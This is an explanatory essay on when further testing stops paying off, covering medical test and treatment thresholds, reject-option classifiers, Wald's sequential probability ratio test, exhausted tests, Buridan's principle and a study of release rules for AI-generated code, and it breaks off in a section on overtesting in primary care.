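# When "test further" never ends: overtesting, open-ended waiting and prolonged AI evaluation

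## Three choices: act, hold back, or test first

Decision analysis is the study of how to choose well when important facts are uncertain. Many of its problems depend on the unknown answer to a yes-or-no question. A doctor must decide whether to start treatment without knowing whether a patient has a disease, and a regulator must decide whether to take a product off the market without knowing whether it is dangerous. Either can act at once, hold back, or gather more evidence before deciding. People and institutions sometimes keep gathering evidence when they would do better to decide. Doctors call it overtesting when no likely result would improve the decision enough to justify the test's cost and harm. Developers and governments face the same difficulty when they test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and a rival may release a comparable system while the testing continues.

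The standard model of the three-way choice comes from medicine. In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a simpler version, for choosing whether to treat when no test is available. They added testing in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), which teachers still use as a tutorial. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues rank the model among the most significant advances in medical decision-making and regret that few clinicians apply it at the bedside.

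### The treatment threshold

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease, and has no way of learning more. The treatment helps the sick and harms the healthy. Since the patient is either sick or healthy and the doctor either treats or doesn't, there are four possible outcomes, each with some value to the patient. Pauker and Kassirer needed only two differences between those values. The benefit, B, is how much better off treatment leaves a sick patient, and the harm, H, is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one. B and H can be measured in years of life, in money or on a scale of preference, as long as both use the same unit.

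Write p for the probability that the patient is sick. Treatment brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. The two balance when

p × B = (1 − p) × H, or p = H / (H + B).

This balance point is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which acting is better than not acting when no test is available. It depends only on the ratio of B to H. If a sick patient gains as much from treatment as a healthy one loses, the threshold is 50%, and it falls as the treatment becomes safer or the disease more deadly.

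Doctors use such thresholds whether or not they calculate them. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives two examples. Doctors may treat for malaria on a modest suspicion because malaria kills quickly, but they want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, reports that the threshold for treating pneumonia with antibiotics may be below 10%. It also reports that many physicians would start blood thinners for a suspected blood clot in the lung at a probability of 5 to 10% if the patient's allergy ruled out the definitive scan.

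Averages are the right way to compare the choices because a doctor cannot be right every time. The chapter argues that a doctor should follow the strategy that yields the most good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions, even though some patients would have done better with the other choice.

### What a test adds

Now suppose a test exists. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of sick people who test positive, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of healthy people who test negative. The test also does some harm, R, which covers risk, discomfort and expense in the same units as B and H. A doctor who orders the test intends to treat after a positive result and hold back after a negative one.

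Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the 1980 thresholds by comparing the test with whatever the doctor would have done without it. For a patient with a low probability of disease, the doctor would have done nothing. Against that baseline, testing brings the benefit B to the sick patients who test positive, inflicts H on the healthy patients who test positive, and costs everyone R. The doctor should prefer the test to doing nothing when

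p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − R > 0.

Setting the left side to zero and solving for p gives

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + R] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B].

Below this probability, doing nothing is better than testing. Apart from the term R, the inequality predates its use in modern medicine. Böttcher and Felder trace it to Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce left out places so exposed to tornadoes that people would take precautions without a forecast.

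Pauker and Kassirer covered that case as well. For a patient with a high probability of disease, the doctor would have treated anyway. Against that baseline, testing spares the healthy patients who test negative a needless treatment, denies treatment to the sick patients who test negative, and again costs everyone R. The doctor should prefer the test to immediate treatment when

(1 − p) × Sp × H − p × (1 − Se) × B − R > 0,

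and the same algebra gives

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − R] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B].

Above the test-treatment threshold, it is better to treat at once than to test. Testing first is the best choice in the middle zone, between the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. The treatment threshold lies inside this zone, unless the test is so harmful or uninformative that the zone vanishes.

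### A worked example

In this example, a sick patient gains nine times as much from treatment as a healthy one loses (B = 9, H = 1). The test is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, and its own harm is slight (R = 0.02). The treatment threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The testing threshold is 0.12/8.2, about 1.5%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.88/1.8, about 49%.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of disease, which is exactly the treatment threshold, so without a test, treating and not treating are equally good choices. One hundred of them are sick and 900 are healthy. The test is positive for 90 of the sick and 90 of the healthy, so a patient with a positive result has a 50% chance of being sick. It is negative for 10 of the sick and 810 of the healthy, so a patient with a negative result has a 1.2% chance. The 50% chance is just above the test-treatment threshold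 and the 1.2% chance is just below the testing threshold, so the doctor treats the 180 patients who tested positive, sends the other 820 home, and has no reason to test anyone again.

The test was also well worth doing. The 90 sick patients the doctor treats gain 810 units in total, the 90 healthy patients treated lose 90, and subtracting 20 for testing the whole group leaves a net gain of 700. Treating all 1,000 patients or none of them would give a net gain of zero. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is always most useful for a patient exactly at the treatment threshold, where the doctor would otherwise have no reason to prefer treating or not treating.

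The harm of the test narrows the zone from both ends. With R = 0.3, as for an unpleasant invasive procedure, the zone in this example shrinks to between 4.9% and 33%. At R = 0.72 it disappears, and the doctor should choose between treating and not treating without testing. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, write that where tuberculosis tests are invasive or scarce, the better course for a patient with a barely sufficient probability may be to "wait and see".

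### How firm the numbers are

The algebra is beyond dispute, but the inputs are not, and estimates of the threshold can differ widely, as the tuberculosis literature reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues shows. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of the drugs put the treatment threshold for one hard-to-confirm form of tuberculosis at around 2 to 3%. When asked directly, most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50%. In one survey of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the stated threshold was 52.5%, while a calculation from their own estimates of the harms gave 2.8%. Adding cost and regret to the calculation raised it only to 11.9%.

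De Rooij and colleagues suspect that clinicians count a death from a needless treatment as worse than a death from an untreated disease, though they treat the point as unsettled. If so, part of the gap is not a mistake, because that view makes H larger and so raises the threshold. But the Rwandan respondents could include regret in the calculation, and their calculated threshold was still far below the one they stated, so values alone probably do not explain the gap.

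A less obvious mistake is to define "disease" wrongly. Djulbegovic and colleagues show this with patients who have had one blood clot and may have another. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on placebo had a second clot, against 1.3% of those on the blood thinner rivaroxaban, and the drug raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If "disease" means the second clot, the formula gives a treatment threshold of 83%, which no guideline would accept. This counts the second clot twice, as the event whose probability is in question and as the harm that treatment prevents. If "disease" means the tendency to clot, which the first clot has already established, the question becomes how high the risk of a second clot must be to justify the drug. The answer is 5.9% for a patient who considers bleeding and clotting equally bad, and 0.3% for one who considers a clot 22 times worse. Anyone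 who applies the model to another field therefore has to say first whether the uncertain thing is a hidden condition or the event it may lead to.

The 1980 formulas also assume that a test comes back either positive or negative, whereas many tests return a score. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that this assumption makes the middle zone too narrow. With a score, a doctor can choose the cut-off for treatment to suit the patient, requiring a more extreme reading from someone who is probably healthy. The test can then be useful at probabilities where a fixed cut-off would make it worthless, so doctors who test outside the calculated zone may not be testing too much.

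### One test, then a decision

Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds apply when the doctor tests once and then either treats or does not. De Rooij and colleagues describe the 1980 model as one for a "final diagnostic test", and *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* likewise applies the thresholds to a "final, additional test".

The word "final" matters because the availability of another test can change the decision. In the example, a positive result moves a patient who starts at 5% to 32%. If no other test exists, the doctor compares 32% with the treatment threshold of 10% and treats. But if a second test is available, equally accurate and with errors unrelated to those of the first, 32% lies well inside the middle zone, and the reasoning that favoured the first test favours the second just as much. The same is true for a patient who starts at 20% and falls to 2.7% after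 a negative result.

With the numbers in the worked example, one test is certain to move a patient out of the middle zone only if the starting probability is between about 9.6% and 11.8%. The patient at 10% falls in that range, but patients elsewhere in the zone could still be in it after the test. The model has no rule for them, because R is the harm of one test and the formulas don't account for further tests the doctor might order later. Böttcher and Felder work out the best order for two or three tests, but their plans have a fixed maximum length, and how to end a series without one is a separate problem.

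### The option to decline

Engineers arrived independently at a similar three-way choice while working on machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow described a recognition system with one output channel for each character and an extra channel for characters too doubtful to identify. VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, credits that paper with the first use of rejection in classification. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then worked out the general relation between such a machine's error rate and its rejection rate. Rejecting more characters reduces errors but leaves more characters unread.

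*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises Chow's model, which assigns a loss to every wrong answer and every refusal to answer. Under this model, the machine should decline when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from refusing.

The rule's main assumption is that declining closes the case. In the medical example, calling a patient healthy has an expected loss of p × B, because the patient may be sick and miss the treatment. Calling a patient sick has an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. If declining has a fixed loss R, a classifier should decline whenever p lies between R/B and 1 − R/H. These are Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for a test with Se = Sp = 1, so declining at a fixed loss is mathematically the same as using a perfect test with that loss. With B = 9, H = 1 and R = 0.02, the range for declining runs from 0.2% to 98%, compared with 1.5% to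 49% for the real test with its 10% error rates. Declining looks attractive over nearly the whole scale because R is small and the model counts no further loss afterward.

For a machine that reads characters, this is a fair approximation. A clerk looks at the smudged figure and types it in, which takes a few seconds. But Chow's model leaves out who takes up a rejected case, how long that person needs, and whether an answer ever comes back. If nobody takes up the case, the loss from declining is whatever happens to it while it waits, and there is no reason for that loss to be small or fixed.

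### What happens in the meantime

The interim default is what happens to the patient, product or AI system while the decision is still open. An untested patient usually goes untreated, so delay harms sick people whom the treatment would help. Delay can also harm buyers, because a product already on sale stays on sale even if it later turns out to be dangerous.

Neither threshold formula accounts for the harm of waiting for a test result unless the doctor includes it in R, which is awkward because the harm depends on p. Suppose that the patient in the worked example goes untreated while waiting, and that the delay reduces the treatment's benefit for the sick by a tenth. The testing threshold rises only from 1.5% to 1.6%, but the test-treatment threshold falls from 49% to 34%. A patient at 40%, for whom an instant test would have been the right choice, should now have treatment at once.

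Suppose instead that the patient is already taking the drug when the doctor begins to doubt the diagnosis, the medical counterpart of the product on sale. The patient stays on the drug until the result comes, and a healthy patient bears a tenth of the harm H in the meantime. For simplicity, assume that a short course does a sick patient no good. The test-treatment threshold barely changes, at 46%, while the testing threshold rises from 1.5% to 2.5%. A patient with a 2% chance of having the disease should therefore stop the drug now rather than keep taking it while waiting for the result. The evidence and the test are the same in both versions of the example, so the interim default alone determines whether the delay narrows the middle zone mainly from its lower or upper end.

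De Rooij and colleagues note that tuberculosis bacteria take so long to grow in culture that results often arrive after the doctor has had to decide whether to treat. The patient's condition can also change during the wait, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that the treatment threshold changes with it, because withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient.

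De Rooij and colleagues report figures from a South African study that asked clinicians what they would do for a series of hypothetical patients with HIV. For a stable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis, the answers implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% and, with a rapid molecular test available, a middle zone from 8.2% to 97%. For an unstable patient, the treatment threshold was 3.4% and the zone ran from 0.08% to 23%. So a doctor who sees a stable patient at 30% is right to test first. If the patient becomes unstable before the result comes back, 30% is above the zone, and the doctor should start treatment without waiting.

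## When a series of tests should end, and why it may not

The one-test model doesn't cover what a doctor should do when the patient is still in the middle zone after the first result. Statisticians worked out the missing rule during the Second World War. QuantEcon's economics lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces it to a question that reached the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis, who passed it to Abraham Wald. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a plan in which the investigator decides beforehand how much risk of each kind of wrong choice to accept, then adds cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose.

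A stopping rule is a rule, fixed in advance, for when to stop collecting evidence and decide. It works well under certain conditions, but without them a series of tests can run far too long or never end.

### A running total and two lines

Wald (1945) gave the method its formal theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, and statisticians call it the sequential probability ratio test. It starts from two hypotheses, for example that a patient is sick and that they are well. Each test result has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result in a sick patient divided by its probability in a well one. The test in the worked example is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the well, so a positive result has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a negative result 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

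If the errors of successive tests are independent, the doctor can keep a running product of the ratios. The odds of disease, p/(1 − p), are the starting odds times that product. The doctor treats when the product reaches an upper limit, A, sends the patient home when it falls to a lower limit, B, and tests again while it lies between them.

The error rates determine where the lines go. Let α be the share of well patients whom the doctor ends up treating, and β the share of sick patients whom the doctor ends up sending home. Any series of results that ends at the upper line is at least A times as probable in a sick patient as in a well one. Adding up all such series gives 1 − β ≥ A × α, and the same reasoning at the lower line gives β ≤ B × (1 − α). Wald therefore sets

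A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

Since 1 − β is never more than 1, α is never more than 1/A, however long the doctor goes on testing. This limit holds only if the doctor counts every result. A doctor who ignores the negatives and repeats the test until it comes back positive has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of treating a well patient within ten tries. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, shows that for someone who updates probabilities correctly, the best final decision depends on the results and not on the rule that ended the series.

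Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this test needs, on average, no more observations than any other test with the same error rates. The proof covers sick patients and well patients separately, but not patients who fit neither description.

### The patient at 5%

The patient in the worked example starts at a 5% probability of disease, or odds of 1 to 19. The two thresholds for a single test, 1.5% and 49%, serve here as the stopping lines.

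| Results so far | Odds of disease | Probability | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% | Tests |
| Negative | 1 to 171 | 0.6% | Sends the patient home |
| Positive | 9 to 19 | 32% | Tests again |
| Positive, positive | 81 to 19 | 81% | Treats |
| Positive, negative | 1 to 19 | 5% | Tests, exactly as at the start |

In the last row, a patient who returns to 5% starts a new round identical to the first. In each round, a sick patient goes home with probability 0.1, gets treatment with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and returns to 5% with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Over all rounds, the doctor treats 0.81/(1 − 0.09) = 89% of the sick. A well patient gets treatment with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and also returns to 5% with probability 0.09, so the doctor treats 0.01/0.91 = 1.1% of the well. The treatment rate is 81 times as high for the sick as for the well, which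 matches Wald's formula when the upper line is at two more positives than negatives.

A round takes one test if the first result is negative and two if it is positive, so it averages 1.9 tests for a sick patient and 1.1 for a well one. Dividing by 0.91 to allow for repeated rounds gives 2.09 and 1.21 tests. Since 5% of such patients are sick, the average across all of them is 0.05 × 2.09 + 0.95 × 1.21, or about 1.25 tests.

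So the series is short, and it gives better results than stopping after one test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients (5%) are sick. A doctor who tests each patient once and treats everyone who tests positive will treat 45 of the sick patients and 95 of the 950 well ones. A doctor who follows the two lines will treat about as many sick patients (44 or 45) but only about ten well ones, using some 250 extra tests.

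### What another test is worth

The single-test thresholds are convenient stopping lines but not the best ones, because Pauker and Kassirer calculated them for a doctor who would have to decide straight after the result. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, treated the general case, in which a decision-maker can at every stage either stop and act or gather more information. The aim is to minimise the expected total loss from wrong actions and from the observations themselves. According to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, they found their solutions by backward induction, which means working from the last possible decision back to the first.

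In the worked example, a doctor with no tests left treats any patient whose probability of disease is above 10%. A doctor with one test left uses it when that probability is between 1.5% and 49%, the middle zone from the 1980 formulas. A doctor who may order up to two tests should order the first when the probability is between 0.44% and 87%. With no limit on the number of tests, the zone runs from 0.32% to 97%.

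The reason for the widening is clearest at the low end. If a patient's probability of disease is 1.2%, a positive result would raise it to 10%, the treatment threshold, where treating is no better than not treating. The first test is therefore pointless if the doctor can't order another. But a second test is most useful at 10%, so when one is available, the first is worth ordering because it may lead there. Under the single-test model, this patient would be sent home too early.

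With the wider lines, the doctor treats the patient who started at 5% once positives outnumber negatives by three, and sends the patient home once negatives outnumber positives by two. The series averages 2.55 tests. The doctor treats 98.8% of the sick and 0.14% of the well, and the net gain per 1,000 patients, in the units of the worked example, rises from 365 with the narrower lines to 392. The narrower lines therefore give 93% of the gain with half the tests, so in this example a moderate error in placing the lines reduces the gain only a little.

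The QuantEcon lecture also shows that the rule with a cost per observation is a sequential probability ratio test. In Wald's version, the investigator chooses the error rates, which determine the stopping lines, whereas in the version with costs the lines depend only on the relative sizes of the losses from mistakes and the cost of testing. A companion lecture, QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules*, keeps the cost per observation at 1.25 and raises the loss from a wrong decision from 25 to 100, so that the decision-maker will take more observations before deciding.

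### When waiting costs nothing

The stopping lines move outward as the cost of a test falls. If the cost in the worked example falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the best lines are at 0.03% and 99.7%, and the patient who starts at 5% needs about 3.9 tests instead of 2.55. If the cost is zero, the lines are at 0 and 100%. Imperfect tests can bring the probability very close to either line but never to it, so the doctor never has a reason to stop.

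A low cost per test does not by itself make a series endless. Making each test ten times cheaper adds fewer than one and a half tests to the average series, because each result still multiplies or divides the odds by nine. A series is endless only when the cost is exactly zero, but the cost that affects behaviour is the cost to the person who decides. An official who orders another study may neither pay for it nor suffer the harm that the delay does to patients or buyers, and for that official the cost of waiting is close to zero.

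*Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2026) models a company interviewing an applicant who would be either an asset or a liability. The company can keep interviewing for free and can make an offer at any time until the applicant takes another job, at a moment the company can't predict. It therefore has good reason to make a strong applicant an offer quickly. But the paper shows that, apart from degenerate cases, the company gains nothing by turning an applicant down early, because rejection is worth zero, waiting is worth at least zero, and the next interview might go better.

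### When the test is exhausted

The calculations so far assume that errors in repeated tests are independent, but often they aren't. If a healthy patient tests positive because of some harmless substance in the blood, the substance will probably still be there next week and cause another false positive.

Suppose that every error recurs in the same person when a test is repeated. A doctor tests 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease. The test is positive for 45 of the 50 who are sick and 95 of the 950 who are well. If the doctor tests these 140 people again, all of them test positive again. Each has a 32% chance of disease (45/140) after the first test, the second and the twentieth. A test is exhausted when repeating it no longer changes the probability.

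A doctor can respond to it badly in two ways. One who believes that the errors are independent will calculate an 81% probability of illness after the second positive and 97% after the third, and will treat all 140 people, though 95 of them are well. One who knows that the errors recur, but has learned to test anyone in the middle zone, will keep testing people whose probability is 32% for as long as they come back.

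In the second case, the doctor wrongly uses a middle zone calculated for a different test. A repeat that gives no new information has no middle zone, so the doctor should treat at 32%, as after a final test. Treating the 140 patients gains 9 units for each of the 45 who are sick, or 405 in total, and loses 95 for those who are well, a net gain of 310. The patients get none of this gain if the doctor keeps repeating the test. An equally accurate test of another kind, with unrelated errors, would still be worth ordering before treating.

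### Software that checks its own programs

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study the same decision in software. A language model writes up to ten candidates for a short Python program, working from a specification, and the system scores each one on 30 tests. At each step the system either releases the current program or continues. Another 70 tests, which play no part in that decision, show afterwards whether a program was correct.

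Releasing the first program with a good score would be the same mistake as testing a healthy patient until a positive turns up. Cho and Sun prove that if every step has at least a small fixed chance of a misleading pass, a system that waits long enough is certain to release something on a task it cannot solve. Their own rule accumulates evidence, much as Wald's does, by comparing each score with 170 scores from wrong programs that had still done well. A score that is rare among these counts in favour of release, and the system releases the program when the accumulated evidence reaches 10. Under the assumptions of their proof, this keeps the chance of a release on an unsolvable task to at most 10%.

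Cho and Sun tried the rule on 178 tasks. On 30 of them, the model never wrote a correct program in ten attempts, and the system released nothing. On the other 148, the model wrote at least one correct program, and the system released a program on 114. On the remaining 34, it released nothing despite having a correct candidate, because the evidence never reached the threshold for release.

The 30 tests were too easy to settle the matter quickly. Of the 170 wrong programs in the pool, 24 had passed all 30, so a perfect score was only modest evidence that a program was right. Each perfect score multiplied the total by about 1.56. Five in a row bring it to 9.2, just short of the line, and a sixth takes it across. A program that was correct from the start would not cross the line until the sixth step, and one that first appeared in the last few steps might not cross it before the steps ran out.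 Some of the 34 may belong to this group, so it would be wrong to blame them all on excessive caution.

The caution did prevent false releases. A simpler rule, which released a program once its scores were high and steady, released on 93% of the solvable tasks but also on 23% of the unsolvable ones. Whether the cautious rule's 34 missed programs are acceptable depends on how much worse a wrong program is than none, which is again the question of H and B. Its record of no false releases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule with a true error rate of 5% would make no false releases on 30 unsolvable tasks about one time in five.

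One of the unsolvable tasks is a clear example of an exhausted test. The program had to check whether a list of words follows a given pattern. All ten of the model's attempts were wrong, and each scored 0.967, or 29 tests out of 30. The tenth score gave no information that the first had not, but the system counted each score as new evidence, and its total rose by about 18% a step to 5.5. At that pace, the total would have passed the threshold of 10 on the fourteenth step, and the system would have released a wrong program.

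Cho and Sun's proof assumes that on an unsolvable task, whatever has happened so far, the next score is no more likely to be high than a random score from the pool of failures. A model that makes the same mistake every time violates that assumption, and here the ten-step limit prevented the error. With a looser setting, which needed a total of only 5, the system released on one of the 30 unsolvable tasks at the tenth step, where this sequence of scores would also have reached that total.

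They also prove, more generally, that a release rule's success rate on solvable tasks can exceed its error rate on unsolvable ones only to the extent that the two kinds of task produce different records. The same limit applies to the 140 patients, among whom the sick and the well have identical results, so any rule that relies on this test must treat the same share of each group.

### When the truth lies between the hypotheses

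Wald and Wolfowitz's proof applies when one of the two hypotheses is true. Suppose a doctor has a weak test that is positive in 60% of the sick and 40% of the well. The doctor starts at even odds that the patient is sick and will stop when the probability reaches 99% or 1%. Each positive multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each negative divides them by 1.5, so it takes twelve more positives than negatives to reach 99%, or twelve more negatives than positives to reach 1%. For a patient who is definitely sick or definitely well, testing takes about 59 tests on average.

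If the patient has a mild form of the disease, the test is positive half the time. Positive and negative results then move the total equally, and it drifts towards neither line. Reaching a line takes 144 tests on average (12 × 12), and about one series in ten runs past 300. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the starting point to the line when the evidence favours one hypothesis, but with the square of that distance when the truth is midway between the two. Demanding greater certainty therefore lengthens the series most when neither hypothesis describes the patient well.

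The series does end eventually, half the time at the upper line and half the time at the lower. Either way, the doctor announces 99% confidence in a description that doesn't fit the patient.

Finding sequential tests that stay short in this situation is called the Kiefer–Weiss problem, after the statisticians Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss. Campbell and colleagues mention work on a modified version, which seeks the smallest average number of observations for given limits on the error rates. Such a test ends sooner, but it still allows only two answers, and neither fits the patient.

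### When a continuous quantity needs a yes or a no

A decision-maker with good tests and a well-posed question can still get stuck at the moment of deciding. In *Buridan's Principle* (1984, revised 2012), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues that nobody can guarantee to turn a continuous quantity into a yes or a no within a fixed time. He named the principle after an old philosophical puzzle about a hungry donkey that stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

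Lamport turns the puzzle into a short proof. One bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the donkey starts at some point x between them. A donkey that starts at either bale is still there an hour later. If the laws of physics are continuous, a small enough change in x changes the donkey's position an hour later only slightly. As x moves from 0 to 1, the position after an hour must therefore go from 0 to 1 without jumping, passing through every point in between. So for some starting points the donkey has reached neither bale after an hour. The same holds for a day, or for as long as a donkey can live without food.

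An often suggested remedy, taking a safe default action when you can't decide, doesn't solve this problem because you still have to decide when to take it. In Lamport's example, a driver at a railway crossing resolves to stop whenever it's unclear whether there is time to cross. The driver then has to decide whether it's unclear, which is again a yes-or-no decision about a continuous quantity. "If in doubt, test further" has the same weakness. The doctor no longer has to choose between treating and not treating at 10%, but now has to choose between testing and not testing at each of the two edges of the middle zone.

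Lamport argues that random disturbance doesn't help either. Random vibration makes it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if a ball lands there by accident, vibration is as likely to keep it there as to knock it off. More time does help. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road may hit it while deciding whether to go left or right. If the driver can brake, they will never hit the tree, but they might sit in front of it for a very long time.

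Computer engineers encountered the problem in hardware. A processor has to check at every instruction whether an outside device has sent an interrupt signal, and occasionally it checks just as the signal is changing. A wire that should carry 0 or 5 volts may then carry 2.5, which some circuits register as an interrupt and others do not. Lamport thinks that some early systems probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Engineers dealt with it by giving the processor slightly more time to decide. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short extra wait makes the chance of failure negligible, though never zero.

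Lamport says the principle doesn't show that any given decision will take forever, only that some will take much longer than expected, and he regards it as an open question whether it has ever caused a real accident at a railway crossing. The principle rules out a guarantee that a decision will be reached by a fixed time, but it gives no reason to expect a medical board to hesitate for two years. Other causes, such as exhausted tests or the lack of any penalty for waiting, are far more likely to produce delays of that length. Lamport also notes that the difficulty goes away when the possible inputs are clearly separated, as with the voltages that stand for 0 and 1 inside a computer's memory. A deadline or a maximum number of tests is attractive partly because whether a doctor has ordered three tests is clear-cut in this way, while whether the evidence is strong enough usually isn't.

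### Lines that narrow with time

In a note on the origin of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. The paper's formula gave an infinite time when the alternatives were exactly equal, and the data fitted it perfectly. But the author drew a curve with a finite peak and never mentioned the infinite value.

In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) ask how long a person should take to choose between two items while receiving noisy information about their values and losing a fixed amount for every moment of delay. If the person knows how large the difference in value is, and is unsure only which item is better, the best stopping lines stay constant over time, as in the work of Wald and of Blackwell and colleagues. The person then treats a long, inconclusive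 record as noise and in effect starts again, like the patient who is back at 5% after a positive and then a negative result.

Usually people don't know how large the difference is. A long stretch of balanced evidence then has a natural explanation, which is that the items are about equally good. The wrong choice would cost little, and further information would be worth little, so the person should stop and pick one. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the best lines in this case close in on each other as time passes. Measured on the accumulated signal, they shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/t. An approximate formula gives the estimated difference in value that is enough to justify stopping at time t:

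1 / [2cα²(1/σ² + t/α²)²],

where c is the cost of delay per unit of time, α is the noisiness of the information and σ is the person's initial uncertainty about each item's value. With c = 0.05 and both α and σ equal to 1, this is 10/(1 + t)². After 4 units of time the person should hold out for an estimated difference of 0.4, and after 9 units a difference of 0.1 is enough.

In the mild-disease example, a doctor who considers only two hypotheses is back at even odds after the weak test gives 50 positives in 100 tests, and keeps testing. Another doctor starts with three equally probable hypotheses, that the true rate of positives is 60%, 50% or 40%. Fifty positives in 100 tests are (0.25/0.24)⁵⁰, or about 7.7, times as probable at a rate of 50% as at either of the other rates, so this doctor now gives the 50% hypothesis a probability of 79% and can stop.

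Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In many laboratory experiments, people are less likely to make their usual choice when they decide slowly. But with constant stopping lines, speed and accuracy would be unrelated. Fudenberg and colleagues find that their model with narrowing lines fits the pattern in an experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel.

The argument for narrowing the lines assumes that little is at stake when the evidence is balanced. That assumption fails when a hidden condition is either present or absent. In the worked example, the choice still matters to the patient however mixed the evidence is. But a long series is informative there too. If errors are independent, the chance that the patient who starts at 5% is still undecided after ten tests, using the single-test thresholds, is 0.09⁵, or about six in a million. A doctor who finds such a patient should suspect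 that the assumptions are wrong before blaming bad luck. Either the errors are not independent or the patient is neither simply sick nor simply well, and in both cases an eleventh test of the same kind would add little.

The length of a series of tests is not enough to tell whether it has gone on too long. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any pattern of stopping lines is the best one for some way the loss from delay might change over time. If that loss falls quickly enough, even lines that widen can be right. Someone who accuses a doctor or a regulator of testing too much therefore has to say what is lost by waiting and what the next test could still reveal.

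## Tests that cannot change the decision

A test is worth doing only if at least one of its possible results would lead to a better decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* treats this as a first principle and adds that even a result that changes the treatment is worthless if the new treatment does not help the patient. Doctors often order tests that fail this standard and omit tests that would meet it.

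### Two results, one decision

In the worked example, the doctor treats patients whose probability of disease is above 10% and has a test that is right nine times in ten. A patient with a 0.2% probability of disease would have only a 1.8% probability after a positive result. The doctor would send this patient home either way, so the test has no purpose. If the doctor tests 1,000 such patients, about 102 will test positive, and about two of those will be sick.

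The National Academies chapter describes a man at the high end of the scale, with a 90% probability of coronary artery disease before any test. He has typical angina, which is chest pain closely linked to exertion. An exercise test is abnormal in about 70% of people with the disease and 15% of people without it, so an abnormal result raises his probability to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so they would treat him whatever the test showed. The test would be justified only for a doctor whose treatment threshold was above 76%, which means believing that treatment harms a healthy patient more than three times as much as it helps a sick one.

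The same test can be useful for men with less typical chest pain, about two-thirds of whom have the disease. An abnormal result raises their probability of disease to about 90%, and a normal one lowers it to about 41%. Many doctors would treat at 90% but not at 41%.

Doctors can also overtest a patient whose diagnosis is in doubt, by choosing a test that is too weak. Suppose the patient's probability of disease is 20%, well inside the middle zone of the good test, which runs from 1.5% to 49%. The only available test is positive in 60% of the sick and 40% of the well. A positive result would raise the probability to 27% and a negative result would lower it to 14%. Both are above the treatment threshold of 10%, so the doctor would treat either way. The weak test has its own middle zone, from 7.2% to 13.8%, and the patient is outside it. Many independent weak results could together change the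 decision, as they do in Wald's method, but a doctor who orders only one before deciding learns nothing useful from it.

Even a test that can change the decision may not be worth ordering. At a starting probability of 1.3%, a positive result from the good test raises the probability to just over 10%, so the doctor would treat. But the average gain is 0.007 units, less than the test's cost of 0.02.

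### How often doctors test too much, and too little

Doctors don't record the probability they had in mind when ordering a test, so researchers can't check real decisions against the thresholds directly. Most compare the decisions with guidelines instead. *Overtesting and undertesting in primary care* (O'Sullivan, Albasri and colleagues, 2018) combined 63 such studies from 15 countries, covering 357,171 patients and 47 different tests. More than half the time, doctors ordered 11 of the tests when the guideline advised against it, and 17 others were underused at the same rate.

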